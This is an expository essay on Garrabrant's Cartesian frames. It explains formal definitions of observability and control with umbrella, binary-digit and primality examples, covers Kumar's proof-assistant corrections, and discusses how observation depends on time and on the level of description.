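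Garrabrant considered a looser relation, in which an agent *distinguishes* two events that do not overlap. For any two options, the agent must have a third that matches the first in one event, the second in the other, and either one elsewhere. Suppose the woman can see only whether the street looks wet, which it always does in heavy rain, never does in dry weather, and sometimes does in drizzle. If the worlds record the umbrella and the weather but not the look of the street, she can distinguish heavy rain from dry weather. She observes neither, because some drizzly mornings look the same to her as heavy rain and others look the same as dry weather. Observing an event is the special case of distinguishing it from everything else, and Garrabrant used only that case for simplicity.

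### Observation and control exclude each other

Four worlds give sixteen events. A short lemma rules out most of them without checking every pair of rows: if *S* is observable, every column lies entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it.

To prove it, suppose that *S* is observable but that some column *e* has entries both inside and outside *S*. Pick an option *a*₀ whose entry in that column is outside *S*, and an option *a*₁ whose entry is inside. Since *S* is observable, the agent has an option *a* in if(*S*, *a*₀, *a*₁). If *a* · *e* is in *S*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e*, which is outside *S*. If *a* · *e* is outside *S*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e*, which is inside. Both cases are contradictory, so no column can have entries both inside and outside *S*.

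For example, let *S* be the event that she has her umbrella. The impossible option is to have it if and only if she does not. The earlier argument that an agent cannot know its own action is one case of the lemma, which covers anything that the agent's choice could affect in even one environment.

The lemma makes quick work of the two umbrella tables. An observable event must contain both UR and NR or neither, and both UD and ND or neither. That leaves four candidates: the empty event, rain, dry weather and the whole of *W*. The empty event and *W* are observable in any frame, since one of the two original options will always serve as the third. With the shutters closed, rain fails the test, as we saw, and dry weather fails with it. So the observable events are

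- ∅ and *W* when the shutters are closed;
- ∅, {UR, NR}, {UD, ND} and *W* when they are open.

The smaller table also shows that the lemma gives a necessary but not a sufficient condition. The table's first column contains only rainy worlds and its second only dry ones, yet she does not observe rain, because she lacks a row that opening the shutters would add. No new row could make the event "she has her umbrella" observable, because no row could meet the condition.

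Rohin Shah explained the lemma in the Alignment Newsletter as saying that an observable property must be completely under the environment's control, and added that Garrabrant might not accept the phrase. It describes the lemma well, but such control does not by itself make a property observable, since the environment controls the weather just as much when the shutters are closed and the agent cannot see it.

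The lemma implies that no event is both observable and controllable if there is at least one environment. If an event is controllable, one row lies inside it and another lies outside it. Any column crosses both rows, so it has entries inside and outside the event, and by the lemma the event is not observable. Garrabrant later proved the theorem a second way, by dividing the agent in two, and found that the only exception is an agent that has options but no environments. Its table has rows but no columns, so every condition on the entries holds trivially.

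If an agent can both observe and ensure an event *S*, then *S* is inevitable. Ensuring *S* means that some row lies entirely in *S*, so every column has at least one entry in *S*. Because the agent observes *S*, the lemma implies that every column lies entirely in *S*, so the whole table does too.

A driver who watches her speedometer observes the speed she reads and controls the speed she then brings about by braking. These are different events, so the example is consistent with the theorem, even though she may seem to observe and control the same speed.

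Many events are neither observable nor controllable. At the open window, the woman observes four of the sixteen events and controls another four. The remaining eight are those that contain exactly one world or exactly three. One of them is "she has her umbrella and it rains". She cannot make it happen when it is dry, and rain does not guarantee it, because she may not have her umbrella.

### What follows from what an agent observes

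If an agent observes *S* and *T*, it also observes "not *S*", "*S* or *T*" and "*S* and *T*".

If *S* is observable, so is "not *S*". An option that copies *a*₁ in *S* and *a*₀ outside *S* also copies *a*₀ in "not *S*" and *a*₁ outside it, so swapping the two options proves the claim.

If *S* and *T* are observable, so is "*S* or *T*". Given any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁, the agent has an option *a*₂ that copies *a*₀ in *S* and *a*₁ elsewhere, because *S* is observable. Because *T* is observable, it also has an option *a*₃ that copies *a*₀ in *T* and *a*₂ elsewhere. In any environment, if *a*₃ leads to a world in *T*, it copies *a*₀. If the world is in *S* but not in *T*, *a*₃ copies *a*₂, which copies *a*₀. If the world is in neither, *a*₃ copies *a*₂, which copies *a*₁. So *a*₃ copies *a*₀ in "*S* or *T*" and *a*₁ outside it, as required.

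"*S* and *T*" then needs no separate argument, because it is the same event as "not (not *S* or not *T*)".

When there are finitely many worlds, it follows that the smallest non-empty observable events partition *W*, and every observable event is a union of these parts. With *k* parts there are 2*ᵏ* observable events, which is why there were two with the shutters closed and four with them open. If a quantity has finitely many values, and an agent observes for each value whether the quantity has it, then the agent can chain conditionals as in the proof above and follow a different option for every value.

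Garrabrant concludes that observables include all the information that follows logically from an agent's observations. More precisely, an agent observes every event that her observations settle one way or the other. If she observes whether it rains, she does not necessarily observe whether "it rains or she has her umbrella" is true. Rain implies that event, but on a dry day it depends on whether she takes the umbrella. By contrast, an agent who can ensure an event can also ensure everything it implies, because a row that lies inside an event also lies inside every larger event.

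Unlike most models of agents, frames do not distinguish between an agent's immediate sensory data and what it infers from them. In the earlier example, a woman reads a barometer behind closed shutters. If the needle is low in exactly the worlds where it rains, then "the needle is low" and "it rains" are the same set of worlds and therefore the same event, so she observes both or neither. If *W* includes worlds where the barometer is faulty, she may observe the needle without observing the rain. This difference is due to the possible fault, and it doesn't matter that she can see the needle but not the rain.

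Ordinary knowledge does not include everything entailed by what a person knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* gives the standard example. A complicated theorem of logic follows from any statement, including anything a person knows, but the person may never have grasped the theorem and so may not believe it, which knowledge requires.

The same difficulty arises for observation. Suppose a screen shows a 300-digit number and the woman, who has no computer, must bet on whether it is prime. If she observes each digit, then she also observes whether the number is prime, because finitely many digits determine it. But she cannot make her bet depend on whether the number is prime. So there must be at least one digit she does not observe, even though she can read any digit and bet according to it.

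Under this definition, a bettor observes a digit only if she can combine any two of her options, however elaborate, into one that depends on the digit's value. Some combinations are too elaborate for her to carry out before she has to bet. This limits her choices, but it is hardly a failure to observe the digit. The definition works best for agents that can calculate without limit, or for questions simple enough that the limits do not matter.

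### Too few options, or too many

Garrabrant worked out several more versions of the umbrella table, some with strange results. The table below shows the number of events in each version.

| Frame | Options | Environments | Controllable events | Observable events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutters closed | 2 | 2 | 2 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Shutters open | 4 | 2 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Powerless bystander | 1 | 4 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
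| All-powerful agent | 4 | 1 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Shutters open, meteor possible | 4 | 3 | 0 of 32 | 8 of 32 |

The bystander has a single row, with the entries UR, NR, UD and ND. Other people and the weather determine which of these worlds occurs. Like the stone under the 2018 definition, the bystander can only combine this row with itself, and so observes everything.

Transposing the bystander's table gives an agent with four rows and one column, which decides both whether it rains and who has an umbrella. Each of the fourteen events other than ∅ and *W* contains some but not all of the four worlds, so the agent controls all fourteen. Each of them therefore also splits the agent's single column, so the agent observes none of them.

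The last frame adds a third environment, in which a meteor destroys the earth before the woman is born. Every entry in that column is the same world, M. She therefore has no control, because she cannot prevent any event that includes M or ensure any event that excludes it. She can still ensure that either the meteor strikes or she has her umbrella, and Garrabrant mentions that one could preserve this by treating what an agent ensures as its output. Alternatively, assuming that there is no meteor deletes the third column and restores the four controllable events she had before.

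Yet she counts as observing whether the meteor strikes. This requires that for any two of her options, she has a third that matches the first if the meteor strikes and the second if it does not. The second option itself meets this requirement, because all her options have the same outcome if the meteor strikes. She does not need the window. If we add the meteor column to the table with the shutters closed, she observes whether a meteor has prevented her birth but not whether it is raining. The same is true of any world, even one where she is alive, that comes about regardless of what she does, as long as that world does not also appear in a column where her choice matters.

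The number of observable events can also fall when an agent gains an option. If a woman can only take her umbrella, whatever the weather, the frame has one row and all sixteen events are observable. If she can also leave it, only two are observable. Adding the option to take it only if it rains leaves the number at two, and adding the option to take it only if it does not rain raises the number to four. She controls no events with one option, two events with two or three options, and four events with all four options.

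Gaining a row never reduces an agent's control, because the rows it used to ensure or prevent an event are still there. Pooling two agents' options can even create control over an event that neither agent controlled. If one agent can ensure the event but not prevent it, and the other can prevent it but not ensure it, an agent with both sets of options can do either. Garrabrant originally claimed the opposite, but deleted the claim after Ramana Kumar posted this counterexample in the comments.

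Deleting an environment can add to the events an agent observes but never removes any, because a row that correctly combined two others still does so in the remaining columns.

### Garrabrant's defence and a possible repair

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant argued that in a theory built on choices, the question about observation is "What can I condition my choices on?" An agent with one option can trivially condition on anything, while an agent with too much power cannot condition on anything, because it could always use that power to falsify whatever it was conditioning on. He anticipated the objection that an agent able to do anything should count as all-seeing and one able to change nothing should count as blind. He replied that this objection assumes observing means going to look at something.

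This is a good answer for the all-powerful agent. Its table has only one column, so it has nothing to find out apart from its own choice.

The definition is much less satisfying for the bystander. The claim that the bystander observes everything is only vacuously true, like the claim that all of a childless man's children are doctors. Mathematicians usually welcome such cases, because excluding them would clutter theorems with exceptions. But the definition describes observing poorly, because it doesn't distinguish a paralysed woman looking out at the rain from one who is asleep.

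A reader of the 2018 post proposed requiring that some available policy act differently for different values of a fact, arguing that an agent that can do only one thing cannot *demonstrate* that it knows anything.

The proposal does not carry over to frames as it stands, because the entries of a frame are worlds, not actions. A rainy world is never identical to a dry one, so the bystander's only row already differs between rain and dry weather. Labeling each world with an action, such as carrying an umbrella or not, would still let the bystander's row pass, since it includes worlds with an umbrella and worlds without. We would then have to explain why the umbrella is not the bystander's doing. The meteor would also pass if being dead counted as different from carrying an umbrella.

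It seems better to compare options within a column. Suppose we count an event as observed only if it passes Garrabrant's test and the agent has two options that lead to different worlds in some column inside the event, and two that do so in some column outside it. The bystander then observes nothing, and so does the pine cone, which also has only one option. The woman no longer observes the meteor, since her choices make no difference in that column. With the shutters open she still observes the rain, because her choices make a difference both when it rains and when it doesn't.

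The closure theorem fails under this stricter condition. In the meteor table, the agent would observe rain, because her choice matters both in the rain column and outside it, in the dry column. She would observe dry weather for the same reason. But she would not observe "rain or dry", because the only column outside that event is the meteor's, where her choice makes no difference. An agent could thus observe each of two events without observing whether either of them holds. Anyone who wants a calculus of options therefore has good reason to keep the weaker condition and accept the bystander, though someone trying to say what observing is may prefer to give up the theorem.

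Neither repair helps when an agent that already has a real choice gains another option. Suppose the woman, with her shutters up, can also take a taxi, but only if she books it the night before. She keeps her four old options and gets a fifth, "go by taxi whatever the weather". To observe the rain, she would now need an option to take the taxi if it rains and the umbrella if it is dry, but she has to book before she can see the street. So she no longer observes the rain, by Garrabrant's definition or either repaired version. She observes it again in a new frame that covers only the morning, after she has decided against the taxi, because that frame has no fifth row.

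## Dividing an observing agent into parts

The definition used so far tests an agent's options two at a time. Garrabrant later gave eight definitions of observability, one of them built directly on that test, and argued that they are all equivalent. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a glossary of the theory, lists them. The definitions form four pairs: one about conditional policies, two about splitting the agent up and putting it back together, and one about giving the agent control of a quantity and then taking that control away.

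All eight definitions require a partition of the worlds into finitely many parts, which in this example are rain and dry weather. Garrabrant expected many of the definitions to extend to infinite partitions but did not pursue this.

### One option for every assignment

On the simplest definition, an agent observes a partition if it observes each part. Its companion handles all the parts at once, as the 2018 closure test did, but compares worlds instead of actions. Let *v*(*w*) be the value in world *w*, and let *f* assign one of the agent's options to each value. For every such *f* there must be an option *a* that leads to the same world as the option assigned to whichever value holds:

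*a* · *e* = *f*(*v*(*a* · *e*)) · *e* for every environment *e*.

With the shutters open, the woman has four options and the weather has two values, so there are 4² = 16 assignments. In the table below, each row is the option assigned to rain and each column is the option assigned to dry weather. Each entry is the option that carries out the assignment.

| Rain ↓ / dry → | Take | Leave | Only if rain | Only if dry |
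|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Take | Only if rain | Only if rain | Take |
| Leave | Only if dry | Leave | Leave | Only if dry |
| Only if rain | Take | Only if rain | Only if rain | Take |
| Only if dry | Only if dry | Leave | Leave | Only if dry |

Her four options cover all sixteen assignments, four each. Assignments repeat because "take" and "only if rain" have the same result when it rains, so it makes no difference which we assign to rain. With three levels of rain, eight policies would cover 8³ = 512 assignments.

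These two definitions agree because an agent that observes every part can chain conditionals, one for each value.

### Two agents, each with a promise

The additive definitions split the woman into one agent who is promised rain and another who is promised dry weather.

To assume that an event holds, we keep only the columns that lie entirely inside it, as we did when we removed the meteor's column earlier. Assuming rain at the open window leaves one column, with the entries UR, NR, UR and NR. Deleting the duplicate rows gives an agent who chooses between taking the umbrella in the rain (UR) and leaving it (NR). Assuming dry weather gives an agent who chooses between UD and ND.

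An operation called the product recombines the two agents. Each option of the combined agent is a pair, with one choice from each agent, and the environment picks which choice counts. Garrabrant describes this as two games, with the environment choosing which one to play.

| Rain agent, dry agent | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take, take | UR | UD |
| Leave, leave | NR | ND |
| Take, leave | UR | ND |
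| Leave, take | NR | UD |

This is the same table as the one for the open shutters. Under the additive definitions, an agent observes a partition if its frame, ignoring duplicate rows and columns, is such a product with one agent for each part. One version requires only that suitable agents exist, while the other requires them to be the agents we get by assuming each value in turn.

If the shutters are closed, assuming rain and assuming dry weather give the same two agents, so their product has the same four rows, but the woman started with only two rows. Splitting and recombining her has added the conditional policies she lacked, which shows that she did not observe the weather.

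The test fails differently for an event she controls, such as having her umbrella. Every column of her table contains a world with the umbrella and a world without it. Assuming either that she has it or that she doesn't therefore removes every column, so the product has no columns.

The proof that the additive definitions agree with the original test is short when there are two parts. Suppose an agent has at least one option and observes *S*. By the column lemma, every column lies entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it, so each column falls under exactly one of the two assumptions. A pair (*a*₀, *a*₁) in the product follows *a*₀ in the columns inside *S* and *a*₁ in the others. The original agent has an option that does this, because it observes *S*. The product also contains every original option *a*, as the pair (*a*, *a*). The two tables therefore have the same rows, apart from duplicates.

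Conversely, suppose a frame is the product of an agent whose worlds all lie in *S* and an agent whose worlds all lie outside it. For any two options (*a*₀, *b*₀) and (*a*₁, *b*₁), the pair (*a*₀, *b*₁) behaves like (*a*₀, *b*₀) in *S* and like (*a*₁, *b*₁) outside *S*, so the product's agent observes *S*.

Garrabrant used this division for his second proof that no agent with at least one environment both observes and controls an event. If the agent can ensure *S*, some row lies entirely in *S*. Part of that row belongs to the agent whose worlds all lie outside *S*, so that agent must have no columns. Likewise, if the agent can prevent *S*, the agent whose worlds all lie in *S* must have no columns. If the agent can do both, the whole frame has no columns.

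The division also explains why the woman controls four events at the open window. The agent of a product controls exactly the events that both component agents control. The agent facing rain controls an event if the event contains exactly one of UR and NR, and the agent facing dry weather controls it if the event contains exactly one of UD and ND. There are two choices from each pair, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 events.

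### A team with limited powers

The assumption that it rains shrinks the woman's environment but takes away none of her options, so Garrabrant does not count the resulting agent as a part of her, or "subagent". The multiplicative definitions, by contrast, divide the woman herself into a team with one member for each kind of weather.

Each member can make a difference only in its own kind of weather. An agent is powerless outside *S* if, whenever a column has an entry outside *S*, every entry in that column is the same world. Here is the member that decides what to do when it rains:

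| | Rain | Dry, with umbrella | Dry, without umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it if it rains | UR | UD | ND |
| Leave it if it rains | NR | UD | ND |

To this member, whether the woman carries an umbrella on a dry day is somebody else's decision. The member for dry weather has the same kind of table, with one column for dry weather and two for the rainy worlds, UR and NR.

The team's options are again pairs of choices, one from each member. Its environments are the ways the two tables can fit together. If it rains, the rain member is in its "rain" column, and the dry member is in the column for whatever the rain member chose. If it is dry, the roles are reversed. No other combination is consistent, so the team has four options and two environments, and its table is the same as the one for the open shutters.

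This way of joining agents is called the tensor product. An agent observes a partition if its frame is the tensor product of members that are each powerless outside their own part of the partition. As before, one version of the definition only requires such members to exist, and another constructs them. Each member is constructed by assuming one value and then adding a constant column for each possible world with another value.

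To see why such a team observes the rain, suppose it could choose (*a*₁, *b*₁) or (*a*₂, *b*₂), where the *a*s are the rain member's choices and the *b*s are the dry member's. Then it can also choose (*a*₁, *b*₂). When it rains, this has the same result as (*a*₁, *b*₁), because the dry member is powerless. When it is dry, it has the same result as (*a*₂, *b*₂), because the rain member is powerless.

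Neither member has to respond to the weather. The rain member can decide the night before to take the umbrella, provided that its decision takes effect only if it rains. Shah describes each member as trying to do something and succeeding only when its own condition holds. But something, such as the friend in the street, has to make the decisions take effect on the right days. The multiplicative definitions therefore keep the dependence on the weather but move it from what the members choose to what they can affect.

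### Updateful and updateless observation

Garrabrant reads the additive definitions as updateful and the multiplicative ones as updateless. An updateful agent that sees rain ignores the dry worlds, as the agent with a promise of rain does. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best across all the worlds. When it observes rain, on Garrabrant's reading, it becomes the version of itself that affects only the rainy worlds, like the rain member of the team.

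When observation is exact, the two readings recommend the same choice. Let *p* be the probability of rain, *u* the value of a world, and *k* the value the woman expects if it is dry. The updateful agent compares *u*(UR) with *u*(NR). The updateless rain member compares

*p* · *u*(UR) + (1 − *p*) · *k* with *p* · *u*(NR) + (1 − *p*) · *k*.

The rain member cannot affect what happens when it is dry, so *k* is the same on both sides. As long as *p* is above zero, the updateless comparison gives the same result as the updateful one.

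Garrabrant prefers the multiplicative definitions, although they are more complicated, because he thinks they handle approximate observation better. An agent can be nearly powerless outside an event if it has only a very small effect on the worlds there. A promise that the event holds is harder to weaken, because assuming an event either keeps a column or deletes it.

Suppose the woman can see only the street. It looks wet on every rainy morning and on one in twenty dry mornings, when somebody has washed it. If it rains on one morning in a hundred, then 10,000 mornings include 100 rainy ones and 495 dry ones on which the street looks wet. If she treated a wet-looking street as an observation of rain and ignored every dry world, she would be wrong on 495 of those 595 mornings. On the updateless reading, the part of her that decides what to do when the street looks wet has power over all of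 the rainy mornings and a twentieth of the dry ones. It chooses a policy by weighing carrying an umbrella needlessly on 495 mornings against getting soaked on 100.

This comparison is a little unfair to updateful agents. A sensible one would set aside only the worlds in which the street looks dry, and would then give rain a probability of 100/595, or about 17%. She would weigh the same mornings as the updateless agent and make the same choice. Garrabrant's version still has one advantage, which is that the updateful agent needs a description that records how the street looks, whereas "nearly powerless when it is dry" makes sense even if the worlds record only the umbrella and the weather. He did not say how to measure a small effect, so this is more a reason to develop the updateless version than a theory of approximate observation. Problems in which the choice affects what the agent sees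 give a stronger reason to distinguish the two kinds of agent.

### Giving the agent the weather and taking it back

The last pair of definitions uses two operations that transfer control between the agent and the environment. Externalizing a quantity gives the environment control of something the agent controlled. Shah illustrates this with Alice, who decides whether to cook or eat out and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalize the decision about cooking, the environment determines it, and the rest of Alice needs a recipe ready in case the decision is to cook and a restaurant ready in case it is to eat out. Internalizing a quantity gives the agent control of something the environment controlled.

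Suppose we internalize the weather in the table for the open shutters. The woman now chooses the weather as well as one of her four options, which gives her eight rows and a single column. The rows lead to only four different worlds, so once we remove duplicate rows, she is the all-powerful agent who can pick any of UR, NR, UD and ND. If we then externalize the weather, the environment decides whether it rains, and she must have one choice ready for rain (UR or NR) and one for dry weather (UD or ND). This gives four options and two environments, as in the original table.

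When the shutters are closed, internalizing the weather also produces the all-powerful agent, this time with no duplicates to remove. Externalizing the weather then produces the same four-row table as before, which differs from the original frame because that had only two rows.

By these definitions, an agent with at least one option observes a quantity if internalizing and then externalizing it gives back the agent's own frame, again ignoring duplicates. In the less specific version, the frame must result from doing this to *some* frame. Garrabrant explains that an agent that controls the quantity can coordinate its other choices with it however it likes. Externalizing removes the control but keeps the coordination, which is all he means by observing.

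Externalizing alone does not have this effect. When the shutters are closed, the woman has no control over the weather for externalizing to remove, so her table stays unchanged. Shah says that externalizing a property ensures that the agent can condition on it, but this is true only if the agent's own choice had already settled the property. This is why the definition internalizes the property first.

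In a reply to a reader, Garrabrant suggested a weaker notion of observation that might fit philosophical intuition better. In this weaker sense, an agent observes a quantity if the agent passes the ordinary test after we externalize the quantity. Alice controls whether she cooks, so by the ordinary definition she cannot observe that decision. In the weaker sense she does observe it, because the part of her that remains after externalizing can pick any recipe to go with cooking and any restaurant to go with eating out. The woman behind closed shutters does not observe the rain in either sense.

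### Kumar's corrections

Ramana Kumar found several mistakes in the proofs while formalizing the theory in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only when every step is explicit. Garrabrant had remarked on "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs" after Kumar's earlier counterexample about pooled options. The problems with the eight definitions were less serious, since some were gaps in arguments for true statements and others were extreme cases where the definitions disagreed.

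In one such case, there are no worlds. The partition then has no values, so the only way to assign options to values is the empty assignment. The conditional-policy definition requires an option that carries out this assignment, so an agent with no options does not satisfy it. The same agent does satisfy the definition based on single events, which requires nothing in this case. Garrabrant removed the conflict by stipulating that there is at least one world.

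Another case is a frame with no options and no environments, when the partition has at least two parts. It passes the additive tests but fails the multiplicative one. Under the multiplicative definition, each member of the team is also an empty table, and there is exactly one way to fit empty tables together, so the team has one environment where the original frame had none. Kumar confirmed that the multiplicative definitions work if they make an exception for agents with no options. The glossary includes such an exception for the definitions that internalize and externalize, but not for the multiplicative ones, so the eight definitions as written there are not quite equivalent.

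Kumar also questioned a step that merges two values of a quantity. Garrabrant had treated the frame that assumes "*S* or *T*" as identical to the product of the frame that assumes *S* and the frame that assumes *T*. The two cannot be identical if the agent has more than one option. With four options, the merged frame has four rows and the product has sixteen, one for each pair of options. The frames can match only after we delete duplicates, and even this needs a proof. With Shah's help, Kumar proved it for events that do not overlap and that the agent observes.

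The multiplicative proof had a similar oversight. Its supposedly complete list of the ways the members' tables can fit together omits some when a table has duplicate columns, because swapping one copy for another gives another way. Kumar repaired the argument by deleting the duplicates first, again using an idea from Shah.

For the last pair of definitions, Kumar noticed that the proof assumes every value of the quantity occurs somewhere in the frame. If the partition included snow but no option or environment led to snow, the proof would provide no agent for that case. He thought he might be able to fill the gap with an agent that has one option and no environments, and said he would try. This repair works, because adding such an agent to a product adds no choices and no columns. By then he had reached all four pairs in his checking. He had reported finished repairs for the merging step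 and the multiplicative definitions, but only a plan for this last pair.

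## How observation varies with time and level of description

A chess player opens with her king's pawn, sees her opponent answer with his, and chooses her second move based on that reply. She has observed the reply, but it is not observable in the frame for the whole game. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* likens a frame to the normal form of a game, with worlds in place of payoffs, so each row of the frame is a complete strategy for her. One strategy opens with the king's pawn and another with the queen's pawn. For the reply to be observable, she would also need a strategy that opens with the king's pawn if he answers with his king's pawn, and with the queen's pawn if he doesn't. That strategy is impossible because she makes her first move before he replies.

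The same problem arises whenever an agent acts, learns something and acts again. Garrabrant's earlier examples avoided it by treating a long course of action as a single choice. If cooperating meant pressing a button every day for five years, all five years would be one row. He then addressed the problem directly with a game much smaller than chess.

### Three digits

Yosef and Zoe together write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe sees it and picks the second, and Yosef sees hers and picks the third. The worlds are the eight possible numbers. Zoe has four options: always write 0, always write 1, copy Yosef's first digit, or write the opposite. Yosef has two choices for the first digit and four ways to choose the third based on Zoe's digit, which gives him eight options.

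| Yosef's option | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe writes the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then the opposite of Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
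| 1, then the opposite of Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

If Yosef observed the second digit, he would have an option that gives the same result as "0, then 0" when Zoe's digit is 0 and the same result as "1, then 1" when it is 1. That option's row would have 000 in the first column and 111 in the second. No such row exists, because the entries in each row all begin with the same digit.

Because of Zoe's last two policies, the row could not even be added to the table. If she copies Yosef, both 000 and 111 fit the description of the missing option, and if she writes the opposite, no number fits it. If Zoe could not see Yosef's digit, the last two columns would disappear and the row would be consistent, but Yosef would still lack the option, since he writes his first digit before he learns hers.

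Yosef can nevertheless use Zoe's digit when he picks the third digit, and Garrabrant wanted the theory to reflect this. Garrabrant therefore externalizes the first digit, so that the environment settles the first two digits and the remaining part of Yosef picks the third. With duplicates removed, the new table has four columns, one for each combination of the first two digits, and 2⁴ = 16 rows, one for each way the third digit can depend on them.

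The second digit, which is Zoe's, is observable in this table because for any two rows, there is a row that follows the first when her digit is 0 and the second when it is 1. For example, "always write 0" gives 000, 010, 100 and 110, and "always write 1" gives 001, 011, 101 and 111. Combining them this way gives 000, 011, 100 and 111, which is the row for copying Zoe.

Yosef loses a choice but ends up with twice as many options because he now needs a plan for each value the first digit could take. In the original table, he chose that digit himself, so a plan for what to write after an initial 1 made no difference in a row that began with 0.

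Garrabrant's general definition is that a quantity is observable *after time T* if it is observable in the frame we get by externalizing *T*. Here *T* is a partition of the worlds, regarded as complete histories, and two histories belong to the same part if they agree up to that time. The partition has two parts for the moment after Yosef's first digit, four for the moment after Zoe's digit, and eight for the end of the game. In the chess game, the opponent's first reply is observable after the player's first move, and his second reply after her second move.

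Zoe's digit already counts as observable when Yosef has written his first digit but she has not yet written hers. The definition requires only that he can use her digit in every choice he still has to make, not that he has seen it by then.

This treatment of time is updateless because it keeps every world throughout the game. An updateful treatment would delete the four numbers that begin with 1 once Yosef has written 0. That would leave the top four rows and two distinct columns, the same structure as the table for the open shutters. Garrabrant preferred to keep all the worlds, which also lets a single frame cover both of Yosef's possible first digits. In *Knowledge is Freedom* he had used a simpler method, joining only policies that agree on the first action, as in the example of the coat and the umbrella. In Yosef's case, the second digit is observable under all three treatments.

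### Giving up control

As time passes in this sense, observable events stay observable and others may join them, while controllable events may stop being controllable and no new ones appear. The eight numbers give 256 events, which divide as follows.

| Moment | Options | Environments | Controllable events | Observable events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first digit | 8 | 4 | 162 | 2 |
| After the first digit | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
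| After the third digit | 1 | 8 | 0 | 256 |

The moment after Zoe's digit has the same figures as the moment before it, because Yosef makes no choice in between.

The half about control is easy to see. If Yosef can ensure an event after the first digit, whatever that digit was, then he could have ensured it from the start by writing either digit and carrying on in the same way. The same argument applies to preventing an event.

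If an agent can observe an event from the start, it can also observe it later. Observing the event from the start means that the agent can combine any two complete options into one that matches the first if the event occurs and the second if it doesn't. A later option consists of several complete options, one for each way the earlier choices may have gone. The agent can combine two later options by combining their complete options case by case. In each case, the two complete options agree about everything already settled. Their combination always copies one of them, so it agrees too and belongs to the same case. Together, these combinations form the combined later option. Garrabrant proves the same for any two times.

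He described time, on this view, as a kind of ritual in which an agent sacrifices control of the world and receives the ability to condition on it. For example, before Yosef writes his first digit, he controls it but cannot observe it, and afterwards he can observe it but no longer control it. The agent may gain little from this exchange. If a woman picks a coat and then an umbrella with her shutters closed throughout, she gives up control of the coat and gains only the ability to match her umbrella to it.

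In the last row of the table, Yosef has only one option left, so he observes everything vacuously, as the bystander does.

Forgetting causes a more serious problem. Suppose a woman sees the morning's weather and tells her son whether to take his umbrella. By noon she has forgotten both the weather and what she told him, and in an office without windows she has to choose between eating lunch in the canteen and in the garden. Her instructions to her son can depend on the rain, but she does not observe the rain in the frame for the whole day, because she has no option that sends her to the canteen if it is wet and to the garden if it is dry. Externalizing the instructions doesn't help, since lunch is then her only remaining choice and she still cannot match it to the weather. By Garrabrant's definition, she observes the rain only after lunch, when she has nothing left to decide.

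So the theorem that observables never shrink is compatible with agents forgetting. The definition counts an event as observable only if the agent can use it in *all* her remaining choices, so something she will forget too soon never qualifies. The device from 2018 handles this case better. If we join only options that agree about lunch, she can make her instructions depend on the rain in every way, so she observes the rain for the purpose of instructing her son. Garrabrant described Yosef as able to observe the second digit "for the purpose of" deciding the third, and observing for a purpose seems to describe forgetful agents better than observing after a time.

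### The hot machine

What counts as observable can also change with the level of description. In the 2020 post *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, Garrabrant describes a program that receives a number and has to answer whether it is prime. The program can work out the answer, which takes a lot of energy and heats the machine. It can also guess without thinking, or waste energy for no reason and then guess. Three letters describe each world: P or N for a prime or nonprime number, A or I for an accurate or inaccurate answer, and H or C for a hot or cool machine.

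| Option | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| Compute and answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH |
| Say "prime" without thinking | PAC | NIC |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | PIC | NAC |
| Waste energy and say "prime" | PAH | NIH |
| Waste energy and say "not prime" | PIH | NAH |

Primality is not observable in this frame. If it were, the program could say "prime" without thinking when the number is prime and "not prime" without thinking when it isn't. That option would be the row PAC, NAC, in which the program always answers correctly and the machine stays cool, but the table has no such row.

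If we leave out the heat by deleting the third letter everywhere, the last two rows become PA, NI and PI, NA, which duplicate the two rows for guessing without thinking. The four different rows that remain contain every combination of an accurate or inaccurate answer for primes with an accurate or inaccurate answer for other numbers, so primality is now observable. Only the description has changed, not the program or the number.

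Anything observable in a fine description is also observable in a coarser one, provided that the coarser one can still express it. This is because an option that copies another in every detail still copies it after we drop some of the details. Adding detail can make an observable quantity unobservable, because it can reveal a difference between an option and what it was supposed to copy.

Control does not depend on the description in this way, because dropping other details does not change which entries are in an event. The program controls its answer's accuracy whether or not the description includes heat. Observing requires more, because the third option must match the whole world that another option leads to, including parts unrelated to the event.

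On this definition, observation is a relation between an agent, a quantity and a level of description, so the question "does the program observe whether the number is prime?" is incomplete until it specifies a level of description. Decision theory has a similar problem. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the problem of small worlds, which Leonard Savage raised. People make decisions using simplified descriptions, and the best act in a simplified description may not be best in a more detailed one.

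### A flaw or the price of looking

One reason to accept this result is that observing often uses resources, and a good theory of choice should reflect that. A program that is told whether the number is prime could give either answer and run either hot or cool, with both depending on primality in any way, so it would have 4² = 16 different rows. The program that has to compute primality has only six. If heat is left out, both programs have the same four rows, so only the finer description shows the advantage of being told, which is real if the machine runs on a small battery.

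A third program cannot compute at all and can only guess, leaving the machine hot or cool. It has the last four rows of the computing program's table. In the fine description, neither program observes primality, so calling primality "unobservable" does not distinguish a program that can find out by heating the machine from one that cannot find out at all. The full tables do distinguish them, since one has six rows and the other four. So does the coarse description, in which the guesser still cannot always be right. The distinction is lost when the fine description's table is reduced to a yes or no. Four of the computing program's rows leave the machine hot (not the same four as the guesser's), and the program can combine any two of these according to primality. A fuller answer would therefore be that it observes primality on condition that it heats up.

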